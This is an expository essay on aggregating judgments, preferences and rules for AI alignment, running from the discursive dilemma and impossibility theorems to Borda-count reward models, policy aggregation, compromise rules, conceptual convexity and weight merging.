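The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published the standard example in 1986, and *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) introduces the subject with it. A court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

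| | The contract forbade it | The defendant did it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge applies the law correctly, a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and yet a majority rejects liability. The defendant wins if the court votes only on the verdict, but loses if it votes on the two conditions and then applies the law. Mongin (2018) points out in *Judgment Aggregation* that the first method respects the judges' final views and the second gives the court a rationale, so one would like the two methods to agree.

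If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the votes average 2/3 on the first condition, 2/3 on the second and 1/3 on liability. These numbers are coherent as probabilities, because they are the chances that a randomly chosen judge accepts the first condition, accepts the second, and finds the defendant liable, which requires accepting both. The contradiction appears only when the court rounds each number to yes or no.

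The law allows four sets of answers: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Every average of law-abiding judges' answers lies in the convex hull of these four points, though the points themselves are not a convex set. Rounding an average can give a point outside the hull, because it treats each number separately. Here it gives (1, 1, 0), which the law does not allow.

Training labels can go wrong in the same way. Suppose three people label whether a request is dangerous, whether a chatbot's answer fulfills it, and whether the answer breaks the rules. All three accept that an answer breaks the rules exactly when it fulfills a dangerous request. If a developer keeps the majority label for each question, the final labels could still say that the answer fulfills a dangerous request without breaking the rules. The model would then learn from an example that every labeler considers impossible.

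### When voting can produce a contradiction

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether some other voting rule could avoid the problem. They proved that none can if it has to meet four conditions and the group votes on at least two separate propositions and on whether both are true:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
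- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also complete and consistent.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the individual answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Anonymity: everyone's judgments count equally.

The proof is short for three judges. Systematicity and anonymity imply that only the number of votes for a proposition matters, and that the same numbers are enough for a proposition and for its negation. Suppose two votes are enough. Then one vote is not, because otherwise the court would accept both a proposition and its negation after a 2–1 split. But in the table, each condition has two votes, so the court accepts both and has to accept liability, which has only one vote.

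Suppose instead that two votes are not enough. Then one vote is enough, because after a 2–1 split the court must accept either the proposition or its negation. If one judge accepts only the first condition, another only the second, and the third neither, the court accepts both conditions and must accept liability with no votes at all. So zero votes are enough, which means three are not, because the court cannot accept both a proposition and its negation. Now suppose all three judges accept the first condition but only one accepts the second, so only that judge accepts liability. The court rejects the first condition but finds the defendant liable, which is again a contradiction.

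Later theorems in List's review don't require anonymity, but the only rules that satisfy the remaining conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's judgments always decide, or similarly useless rules.

There is also a simple test of whether majority voting is safe for a given set of questions. A set of statements is minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true but removing any one leaves the rest consistent. Majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when the possible answers include such a set with three or more members. In the court's case, the set is "the contract forbade it", "the defendant did it" and "the defendant is not liable".

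Two contradictory statements cannot both get majority support, because any two majorities share at least one person, who would have to accept both. Three majorities may have nobody in common, so each statement in a minimally inconsistent set of three can get majority support. Preferences can fail the test too, since "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" are also minimally inconsistent. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority supports each of these statements.

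### Ways out and their costs

Each solution gives up one of the conditions. A group can do without universal domain if its members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then agrees with the middle person on every question, so its judgments are as consistent as that person's. The three judges can't be lined up this way, because Judge 1 would have to stand between the other two for the first two questions and at one end for the third.

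A group can also leave some questions open. If it accepts a statement only when more than two-thirds of its members do, any three accepted statements have a supporter in common, so they can't form a contradiction. When minimally inconsistent sets contain up to k statements, the threshold has to be above (k − 1)/k. In the court's case, no answer has more than two-thirds of the votes, so the court decides nothing. This may be tolerable for a panel that labels training data, because the developer can discard disputed examples, but it is less useful for a system that has to act.

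List considers it most promising to give up the requirement that the group judge each proposition separately. The court could vote on the two conditions and derive the verdict from the law. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Judges can also benefit from voting dishonestly under this method. Judge 3, who thinks the defendant is not liable, can get that verdict by falsely voting that the defendant didn't do it. For labeling, though, the method seems reasonable when the developer has already fixed the rule. Labelers would answer only the two factual questions, and software would apply the rule.

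Another method picks the consistent set of answers that has the fewest total disagreements with the individuals' answers. In the court's case, the three judges' own sets of answers tie. Each has four disagreements with the other two judges' answers, while answering no to every question has five with the three judges' answers.

Finally, the group can leave the averages unrounded. According to List, averaging probabilities satisfies the counterparts of all the conditions in the theorem. A developer could, for example, withhold any answer with more than a 20% probability of breaking the rules. A probability of 1/3 would then be enough to withhold the answer, and nobody would have to assert a contradiction.

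### Averages that lose what everyone agrees on

An average of coherent probabilities is always coherent, but it can lose something that everyone agrees on. Suppose two experts estimate how often an attack gets past a chatbot's input filter and past its output monitor. They disagree about the rates, but both think the two safeguards fail independently. Averaging their joint probabilities can produce a distribution in which the failures are not independent.

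| | Filter fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Ordinary average | 11% | 11% | 2.02% |
| Geometric average | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.44% |

If the safeguards each failed 11% of the time, independently, both would fail together 1.21% of the time. The ordinary average gives 2.02%, which implies that the failures are linked, though neither expert believes they are. The set of beliefs under which two events are independent is therefore not convex.

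The link makes some sense, because a filter failure is evidence that Expert 1 is right, which raises the averaged estimate for the monitor from 11% to 18%. But the result depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after the experts learn of the failure. If they learn of it first, neither changes their estimate for the monitor, and the average stays at 11%.

The geometric average gives 6.7% in either order and keeps the failures independent. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proves more generally that a group must average values in the ordinary way and beliefs geometrically if its method is continuous and meets three conditions. The group must maximize expected utility, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and respect its members' preferences at least minimally. But geometric averaging can favor an outcome everyone considers unlikely, as it did with the wasps' nest.

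### Beliefs and values averaged separately

An assistant that acts for several people needs both beliefs and values. Suppose Ana and Ben's AI assistant can rent them a market stall for Saturday. Ana would sell ice cream but is 90% sure it will rain. Ben would sell umbrellas but is 90% sure it will be dry.

| | Chance of rain | Value if it rains | Value if it's dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
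| Ana | 90% | −1 | +5 | −0.4 |
| Ben | 10% | +5 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Averaged separately | 50% | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Not renting is worth 0, so Ana and Ben both reject the stall. An assistant that averages their beliefs, averages their values, and then calculates the expected value will rent it.

Other ways of combining beliefs don't avoid this conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs and its values only on individual values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for combining beliefs meets these requirements.

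Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* starts from people's overall preferences. For example, an insurer might ask experts to rank possible policies, then try to form one ranking that respects every unanimous preference and maximizes expected utility. Under some technical assumptions, weak versions of the unanimity requirement make one expert a dictator. The strongest version can be met only if the experts have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

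The assistant could instead average Ana's and Ben's expected values. This gives −0.4, so it would not rent the stall. But this average does not give their values fixed weights. Ana's payoff counts nine times as much as Ben's if it rains, and one-ninth as much if it is dry. Critch and Russell found this pattern for systems that serve people with different beliefs. Mongin shows that the paradox disappears if values may depend on the state of the world without restriction, but then the group's preferences no longer determine its probabilities.

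This unanimous refusal also may not deserve much respect, because Ana and Ben reject the stall based on contradictory beliefs about the weather. Their total payoff is +4 whether it rains or not, so if they agreed to share it equally, each would be certain to gain 2. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, makes the related point that if a system knows more than the people it serves, relying on their separate beliefs gives them worse results. Still, an assistant that rented the stall against both users' wishes, based on a forecast neither believes, would be hard to trust. It would do better to point out their disagreement and suggest that they share the profits.

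From the 1970s on, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that someone who can't decide between two probability judgments should treat every weighted average of them as permissible too, rather than settling on one. He held the same view about values. If you are in doubt between 10% and 90%, ruling out 50% in advance would settle part of a question that is still open. An option is then permissible only if it is best under some permissible combination of probabilities and values. Renting the stall and not renting it both pass this test, so the assistant can't use it to choose between them.

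Levi requires his sets to be convex, so they include averages of the experts' probabilities. In the example of the two safeguards, both experts believe that the failures are independent, but on some of these averages they are not. It is debatable whether someone who is unsure which expert is right should take those averages seriously. They seem right for someone who thinks that one of the two experts must be correct, since each failure is then evidence about which one, but wrong for someone who only wants to record what the experts agree on.

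### Different degrees of patience

People also differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.5 per period and Ben's is 0.9, and their assistant maximizes the average of their discounted values.

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 next period | 6.5 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 in period 10 | 0.01 | 3.49 | 1.75 |
| 13 in period 11 | 0.006 | 4.08 | 2.04 |

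Ana always prefers 10 to 13 one period later, while Ben always prefers to wait for the 13. Under the average of their preferences, 10 now ranks above 13 next period, but 13 in period 11 ranks above 10 in period 10, because Ana hardly cares about anything that far away and Ben's preference determines the ranking. When period 10 arrives, an assistant that still gives them equal weight will take the 10 instead of waiting for the 13 as planned.

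Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that under broad conditions, if people's discount factors differ, any method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it makes one person a dictator or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. They compare this to the problem Mongin studied, because discount factors weight periods much as probabilities weight states of the world. In their laboratory experiments, people chose payment schedules for others who had different discount factors. About three-quarters of the choosers were biased toward the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

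A tempting solution is to average the discount factors themselves and always use 0.7. The assistant is then consistent, but it can reject plans that both people want. Take a plan that pays 48 now, costs 140 next period and pays 100 in the period after that:

- Ana's value: 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = +3
- Ben's value: 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = +3
- Value at 0.7: 48 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −1

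So the set of discount factors that favor this plan is not convex either.

Pitis uses the example of an agent that combines two goals, work and play, to show how much harm the inconsistency can do. Play is worth 0.5 per period with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals. Playing forever is worth 1, working forever is worth 3, and playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, more than any other plan. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the calculation is the same, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

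Pitis proved that no reward function can solve this in general unless it depends on the past. The system can solve it by multiplying the weight of each goal or person by its own discount factor after each period. Once the agent has played for one period, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, so the agent starts working as planned. The system needs to keep only one extra number for each goal.

With the same fix, Ana and Ben's assistant sticks to its plan to wait for the 13. But by period 10, Ana has only about 0.3% of the total weight, even though Ana cares as much as ever about money available right away. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes the two properties in conflict here. Time consistency means that the best plan at one date remains the best at later dates. Time invariance means that preferences stay the same when all the dates move by the same amount. A single person with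 a constant discount factor has both, but the assistant can have only time invariance, by keeping the weights equal, or time consistency, by letting Ana's weight shrink.

Pitis suggests a compromise in which old weights fade over time, so that people follow the first plan for a while and their later wishes gradually regain influence. In one numerical example, a slow fade gave the first decision maker 3.198 of a possible 3.2. The theorem doesn't settle how fast the weights should fade, which is a question of fairness between people's present and future wishes.

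### What preference learning computes

A reward model trained on comparisons of two answers scores each answer, and a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the scores mean when the people making the comparisons disagree.

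They proved that the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives an option a point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. Roughly, the model produces this ranking because training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate matches its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any scores, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers.

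The Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant adds an average of 3.2 units per user, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that don't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

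More data would not help, because comparisons alone do not show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), technical arguments for combining preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, which supports a weighted sum of utilities. However, standard training does not compute this sum.

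The result also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add B′, a slightly worse copy of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, B′, and the other 40% rank them B, B′, A. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. But B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, so it now wins overall with an average of 70%. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) warns that the Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking answers by this average, is badly vulnerable to such near-copies, and that chatbots may often produce them.

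Direct preference optimization trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that this method also favors answers with high Borda scores, but that this can fail in practice. If developers collect more comparisons for some kinds of answers, such as long ones, they unintentionally change the voting rule.

Other voting rules can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. The three majority preferences form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the weakest one and picks B. Whether an answer counts as acceptable to the group therefore depends partly on the voting rule, which the developer may never have consciously chosen.

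### Pooled labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested how pooling affects safety. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without labels showing which standard people had used. Then they gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

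| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On each measure, the pooled model falls between the other two, as a quasi-concave score would require. But a developer who allowed at most 5% harmful preferences would reject the pooled model and accept the harmlessness model, which judges helpfulness no better than chance.

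Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide if people judged similar answers by conflicting standards. For one such model, judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range cut the share of harmful preferences to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. This is a clear improvement, and it doesn't require the developer to know why people disagreed. However, the test covered only the reward models' preferences, not chatbots trained with them.

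People may also misreport their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate an answer 6, 6 and 3, for an average of 5. If the third person reports 0, the average drops to 4, closer to that person's real opinion. The median would stay at 6, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. But using the median would also mean ignoring a minority with a great deal at stake, like the low-income students.

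Conitzer and colleagues propose adding a step to training so that the voting rule is chosen deliberately. Several people would rank the same set of answers, the developer would combine their rankings using an openly chosen rule, and the reward model would learn from the combined ranking. In another version, developers would train a model to predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings for a representative population. This could correct for a pool of raters with too many high-income students, but it would still need a rule for combining the ratings, and every such rule has weaknesses of the kinds described above.

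### Voting on whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting to policies instead of single answers. Each person has a reward function. If a developer trains on the sum of these functions, doubling one person's rewards can change the resulting policy, even though it doesn't change what that person wants. A developer who infers rewards from behavior can't tell from the data which scale is right.

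The paper therefore scores a policy, for each person, by the share of all possible policies that the person considers no better. This share is measured by volume in the space of expected visit counts, and it doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards. There is always a policy that every person considers at least as good as about 37% of all policies (exactly 1/e), however many people there are and whatever they want.

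The proof uses a policy that averages all the others. Its visit counts are the center of gravity of the set of possible visit counts, which is convex. Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the center of gravity of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each person's reward function defines such a cut, and the policies that person likes less than the averaged policy lie on one side of it.

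For example, suppose a system repeatedly chooses among three actions and each of three people dislikes a different one. If the system takes each action a third of the time, each person prefers this to the 4/9 (about 44%) of possible policies that take their disliked action more often. No policy can do better for all three people, because every policy takes at least one action a third of the time or more.

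The central policy provides only a guarantee, since it ignores what people want. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the policy that gives everyone the highest possible share. This is practical because, for a given share, each person's requirement is a minimum expected score, so the policies that satisfy everyone form a convex set. Once the volumes are known, standard methods can quickly find a policy in that set. Finding the policy that the most people approve of is much harder, because the system must also work out which people to satisfy. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard if each person approves of less than the top eighth of policies, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist in that case.

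In a simulation, a system could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Each person's penalties for incidents had a randomly chosen scale. Maximizing the sum of rewards almost ignored one person and gave a Gini index of 0.44, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well. Maximizing the lowest reward gave 0.29, because that method also depends on the scales. The Borda count and the search for the highest share both gave about 0.02.

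The comparison favors methods that ignore scale, because the researchers rescaled everyone's results to a 0-to-1 range before measuring inequality. That is fair if the scales are arbitrary, as they were here. But if one person really loses four times as much from an incident, ignoring scale repeats the college chatbot's mistake. A developer who wants to account for such differences needs information that neither comparisons nor observed behavior provides, such as what the grant is worth to a student who can't otherwise afford college.

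## Blending two principles into one compromise rule

When two sides disagree about how an AI system should behave, a developer can also skip the voting and write a single rule that falls between what they want. This compromise may be worse than either side's rule, even if both of those rules are defensible.

### Half a lion and half an eagle

Economists call preferences convex if, whenever two bundles of goods are each at least as good as a third, every weighted average of the two is also at least as good as the third. For example, someone who would be content with two loaves of bread or two blocks of cheese is usually at least as happy with one of each. A score that represents such preferences is quasi-concave.

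The standard counterexample is a zoo that can afford either a lion or an eagle, which cost the same and which the zookeeper values equally. Half a lion and half an eagle would also fit the budget, but the zookeeper would not want them. Keeping a lion until June and an eagle from July might suit visitors very well, so even here the answer depends on whether we average the animals or the time each one is kept.

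The economist Harold Hotelling pointed out that such a buyer never chooses from the middle. The zoo buys a lion if lions become slightly cheaper and an eagle if eagles do. Its purchases can reveal a gap, but not how bad the options inside it are. A developer who infers rules from human decisions has the same problem. If people always choose one of two clear policies, the developer can't tell from their choices whether a compromise between them would be slightly worse or disastrous.

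### Compromise or coin flip?

In 2020, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a quick test for a compromise between A and B, which is to compare it with a coin flip between them. The Waiter's Pad's *Compromise or Coin Flip?* (2021) quotes a spoken version from an interview: "would you take the compromise or the coin flip?"

If f scores the options, the test compares the compromise's score, f(½A + ½B), with the coin flip's average score, ½f(A) + ½f(B). Buterin calls a situation convex if the coin flip scores higher, because the graph of f then sags in the middle. Confusingly, economists use the word in nearly the opposite sense, since convex preferences favor the middle.

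The test is stricter than acceptability requires. Suppose A scores 10, B scores 4 and the compromise scores 6. A coin flip between A and B averages 7, so the compromise fails the test, even though it is better than B and passes any standard that both A and B pass. Preferring the coin flip is a warning sign mainly when A and B are about equally good, because the compromise is then probably worse than both.

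The test also assumes that the coin flip matters only for its results. Someone who values a fair lottery for its own sake, as Diamond did, might choose the coin flip even if the compromise were just as good.

### Why the middle can be worse

Some actions do little until they reach a minimum size. The interviewer, Julia Galef, once took only two-thirds of a course of antibiotics for strep throat and came to favor taking either the full course or none. Buterin's example is war, where fighting in either of two places is better than fighting in both. Another example is a Covid travel ban. If infections double every four days, halving infected arrivals delays an outbreak by only about four days, so half a ban is very disruptive and does little good.

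Fixed costs cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital has a budget of 150 and can open a heart unit, a stroke unit or both. Each unit costs 60 to open, and each patient costs 1 to treat. The hospital can treat 90 patients if it opens one unit, but only 30 if it opens both. This matters less with a larger budget. With 1,000, the hospital can treat 940 patients with one unit and 880 with both.

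Money doesn't help when the options are incompatible conventions. "03/04" means April 3 if the day comes first and March 4 if the month does. Either convention works alone, but a chatbot that writes half of its dates each way leaves readers guessing about many of them. A single coin flip is a good way to choose the convention, as long as everyone then follows the result.

The Waiter's Pad also lists cases that favor the middle, including an omnivore's diet and the harm that medical treatment can cause. Medicine has cases of both kinds. Half a course of antibiotics may be worse than none or all of it, while a moderate dose of another drug may be better than none or the maximum. Developers have to examine the particular choice, because the general subject doesn't determine whether a compromise is better.

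### Checkerboard laws

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a kind of compromise that seems wrong even when it has no practical drawbacks. He imagined a country divided over abortion whose legislature bans it for women born in even years and permits it for women born in odd years. Such laws, which he called "checkerboard" statutes, settle a dispute about principle by treating people differently on grounds that neither side considers relevant.

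Dworkin's argument has roughly four steps:

- Most people reject checkerboard laws on matters of principle, although they accept arbitrary divisions on some other matters, such as zoning.
- Fairness does not explain this. If everyone should have a share of political power, a law that gives each side part of what it wants seems fairer than one that gives the majority everything.
- Justice does not fully explain it either. Someone who considers an abortion ban unjust should prefer a ban on half of women to a ban on all of them, because it does less injustice.
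- The best explanation is therefore a separate ideal, which Dworkin called integrity. It requires the state to act on one coherent set of principles, and the principle that justifies half of a checkerboard law condemns the other half.

Dworkin accepted some compromises. Two sides may bargain over which principles the law should adopt, as long as the state then applies the result consistently. A time limit on abortion could satisfy this condition if some principle explains why the stage of pregnancy matters. It is hard to think of a principle that would explain why a rule should depend on the year the woman was born.

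Robert Westmoreland agrees with part of Dworkin's general view but rejects the claim that integrity is the *only* value this kind of unequal treatment violates. If it also violates another value, such as justice, the fourth step fails, but checkerboard laws may still be as objectionable as Dworkin thought.

A defender of checkerboards can accept the second and third steps and stop there. If 51% of voters support a ban and 49% oppose it, a winner-take-all law gives the 49% nothing, while a checkerboard gives both sides something. Birth years are also about as arbitrary as coin tosses, and a coin toss seemed a fair way to allocate one treatment slot between two patients.

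Scarcity prevents the hospital from treating all patients equally, so the best it can do is give each an equal chance. A legislature can treat all women alike but chooses not to. This difference seems to matter little to the losing side, who would still rather have half a victory, but it considerably weakens the comparison with a fair lottery.

Whether a compromise treats like cases alike also depends on what it divides. Suppose one side wants manufacturers to pay $10,000 for a defect and the other wants them to pay nothing. A checkerboard compromise would make car manufacturers pay the full amount and exempt washing-machine manufacturers, while averaging the amounts would make both pay $5,000. If each original rule sets equal payments for like cases, their average does too, which means the set of such rules is convex. Outcomes such as "banned" and "permitted" can't be averaged this way,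 so the only compromises left are to divide the cases or toss a coin.

Equal payments satisfy integrity only if a principle supports paying half. That principle might be that unavoidable losses should be shared. A legislature can also create a checkerboard by accident, because majorities on separate questions can contradict each other, as they did with the three judges.

### Concepts as convex regions

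The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gives a reason to expect convexity. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or weight, with similar things close together. He proposes that natural concepts occupy convex regions of this space. For example, if two shades are both red, so is every shade between them.

One argument starts from prototypes. Suppose we classify each thing by the most similar typical example. A point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when

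|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|²

Expanding both sides and canceling |x|² gives

2(q − p) · x ≤ |q|² − |p|²

The left side is a weighted sum of x's coordinates, so if two points satisfy the inequality, every average of them does too. The region for p consists of the points that satisfy one such inequality for each rival prototype, so it is an intersection of convex sets and therefore convex.

The philosopher Martin Peterson applied this method to ethics. Each moral principle has a paradigm case, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm it most resembles. In an early study, up to 90% of participants chose the same principle for some of the typical cases. Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Gert-Jan Lokhorst objected that the similarity judgments the method relies on were underspecified and subjective. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, answered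 with data from 475 students, which they take to show that moral principles can be modeled as regions.

Peterson and Gärdenfors have since proposed using such spaces to measure value alignment in AI. They represent human values and norms as regions and estimate how closely an AI system's judgments match them.

Even if this works, it supports averaging cases, not principles. If fairness governs two cases, it should also govern the cases between them, which helps a system choose a principle in a new situation. This does not show that a rule halfway between fairness and autonomy is a good one. Hernández-Conde also disputes the thesis itself, arguing in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions.

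### Tests in neural networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural networks form convex regions too. They used networks for images, human movement, speech, text and pictures of blood cells. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. For pairs of inputs that a network put in the same class, the researchers took ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two lists, passed them through the remaining layers, and counted how many stayed in the class.

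A second measure allows for curved regions. It links each data point to its ten nearest neighbors, finds the shortest path between two members of a class, and counts how many points on that path belong to the class.

Both scores were well above what random labels would produce, and further training on a specific task generally raised them. Before this training, the network's straight-line score for human movement rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last. The last layer's structure guarantees the 100%, so the real evidence is the scores in earlier layers. In the last layer, each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, plus at most a constant, and the network picks the class with the highest score. If "sleeping" scores higher than "sitting" at two points, it also scores higher at every average of them.

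Classes that were more convex before the extra training tended to be easier for the network to recognize afterward. The correlations were 0.22 for the curved measure and 0.24 for the straight-line one, so convexity accounts for only about 5% or 6% of the variation in how well the network recognized different classes. Jensen (2025) reports in *Peeking inside AI brains* that the researchers hope developers could encourage convex regions during training and bring machine concepts closer to human ones.

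Some evidence goes against the second part of that hope. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) compared how six vision models and people chose the odd one out of three pictures. Training the models to classify images raised their convexity scores by an average of 26.9 percentage points, but raised agreement with people by only 0.6. The change in agreement ranged from a 7.4-point drop to a 10-point gain. Adjusting the original models to agree with people raised agreement by 13.7 points and convexity by 3.1. None of these experiments tested a category like "acceptable".

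### Choosing the dimensions

The space of inputs can have gaps even when there is convexity in a network's last layer. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a network with just two layers can put two disconnected groups of inputs in one class.

The robot and the pillar are an example. If we square each steering number, the two separate acceptable ranges become one, from 0.36 to 1. Steering −1 and +1 both have a square of 1, so the average of their squares is also 1, which is within the acceptable range. But the average of the steering numbers themselves is 0, which sends the robot into the pillar. A developer who finds a convex "acceptable" region inside a network therefore can't infer that averaging the network's actions is safe.

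Tětková and colleagues prove that stretching, rotating or shifting a space preserves straight-line convexity, but their proof doesn't cover squaring. If we could choose any dimensions we liked, we could make any standard convex by using a single dimension that is 1 for acceptable behavior and 0 for everything else. The claim that acceptable behavior is convex is therefore informative only if something else fixes the dimensions first. Peterson uses people's similarity judgments to fix them, so the critics' objection to those judgments matters.

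Norms that offer alternatives can leave a gap in the acceptable set, as the pillar did, even when the dimensions are natural. Someone who breaks a borrowed laptop's screen may have to either repair the screen or replace the laptop. Half a repair combined with half a replacement satisfies neither requirement.

### A chatbot that hears complaints

Suppose a company has a chatbot that advises employees about problems at work. It could follow a secrecy rule and never pass anything on to the human resources department (HR), or follow an openness rule and pass everything on. Either rule is consistent and defensible if employees know which one applies.

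Of 100 employees with a problem, 30 want HR to know about it. The other 70 will talk to the chatbot only if their conversations are certain to stay secret. The company could compromise by passing a random half of all conversations to HR, or it could let each employee decide whether to share theirs.

| Rule | Employees who confide | Cases that reach HR |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 100 | 0 |
| Openness | 30 | 30 |
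| Pass on a random half | 30 | 15 |
| One coin flip between secrecy and openness | 65 on average | 15 on average |
| Employee decides | 100 | 30 |

Reporting a random half of the complaints to HR fails Buterin's test. On average, a single coin flip for all complaints, with the result announced, sends the same number of cases to HR and lets 35 more employees get advice. The compromise is a half-measure because secrecy is worth little to the 70 employees unless it is complete. It is also a checkerboard because chance decides which of two similar complaints the chatbot keeps secret.

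If the company hid the rule and employees assumed secrecy, all 100 might confide and 50 cases would reach HR. Those figures look better than either original rule's, but about 35 of the 50 cases would come from people who never agreed to share them. As in the broken kettle example, the measures are not enough without a requirement of honesty.

We can describe each rule by the share of conversations it passes on when the employee agrees and the share it passes on when the employee does not. Secrecy is (0, 0), openness is (1, 1), and passing on a random half is (½, ½), halfway between them. The other compromise, letting the employee decide, is (1, 0). That point is not on the line between secrecy and openness, so no weighted average of the two can produce it.

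Suppose the company accepts any honest rule under which at least 80 employees confide *or* at least 25 cases reach HR. Secrecy and openness both pass but the random half fails, so the acceptable set is not convex. If the company requires both conditions, secrecy and openness fail too. The only rules that pass never share a conversation without consent and share at least five-sixths of those employees consent to share. These rules form a convex set, which includes letting the employee decide. Letting the employee decide also meets Dworkin's demand for a single principle, since the employee's choice explains why the chatbot passes on some complaints and keeps others secret.

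## Why averaging network weights can work at all

A developer with two trained models can average their weights and see how the result behaves, without having to write a rule that falls between the two models.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function. If two networks have the same layout, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and merging replaces each pair with its weighted average.

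It is surprising that merging works at all. A network multiplies weights from different layers together and applies a nonlinear function between layers, so its output is far from a linear function of its weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) notes that, for this reason, it isn't obvious why points between two trained models should perform well.

### Two neurons in a different order

Consider a network with one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and replaces a negative result with 0. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and adds the two. Network A has these weights:

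f(x) = 1 × max(0, 1 × x) + (−1) × max(0, −1 × x)

If x is 3, the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. If x is −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the output is −3. The network therefore computes f(x) = x. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, which doesn't change the sum.

| Network | Neuron 1 (input, output) | Neuron 2 (input, output) | Function |
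|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Averaging the weights of A and B gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. Choosing A or B at random would still always give x, and so would averaging their outputs.

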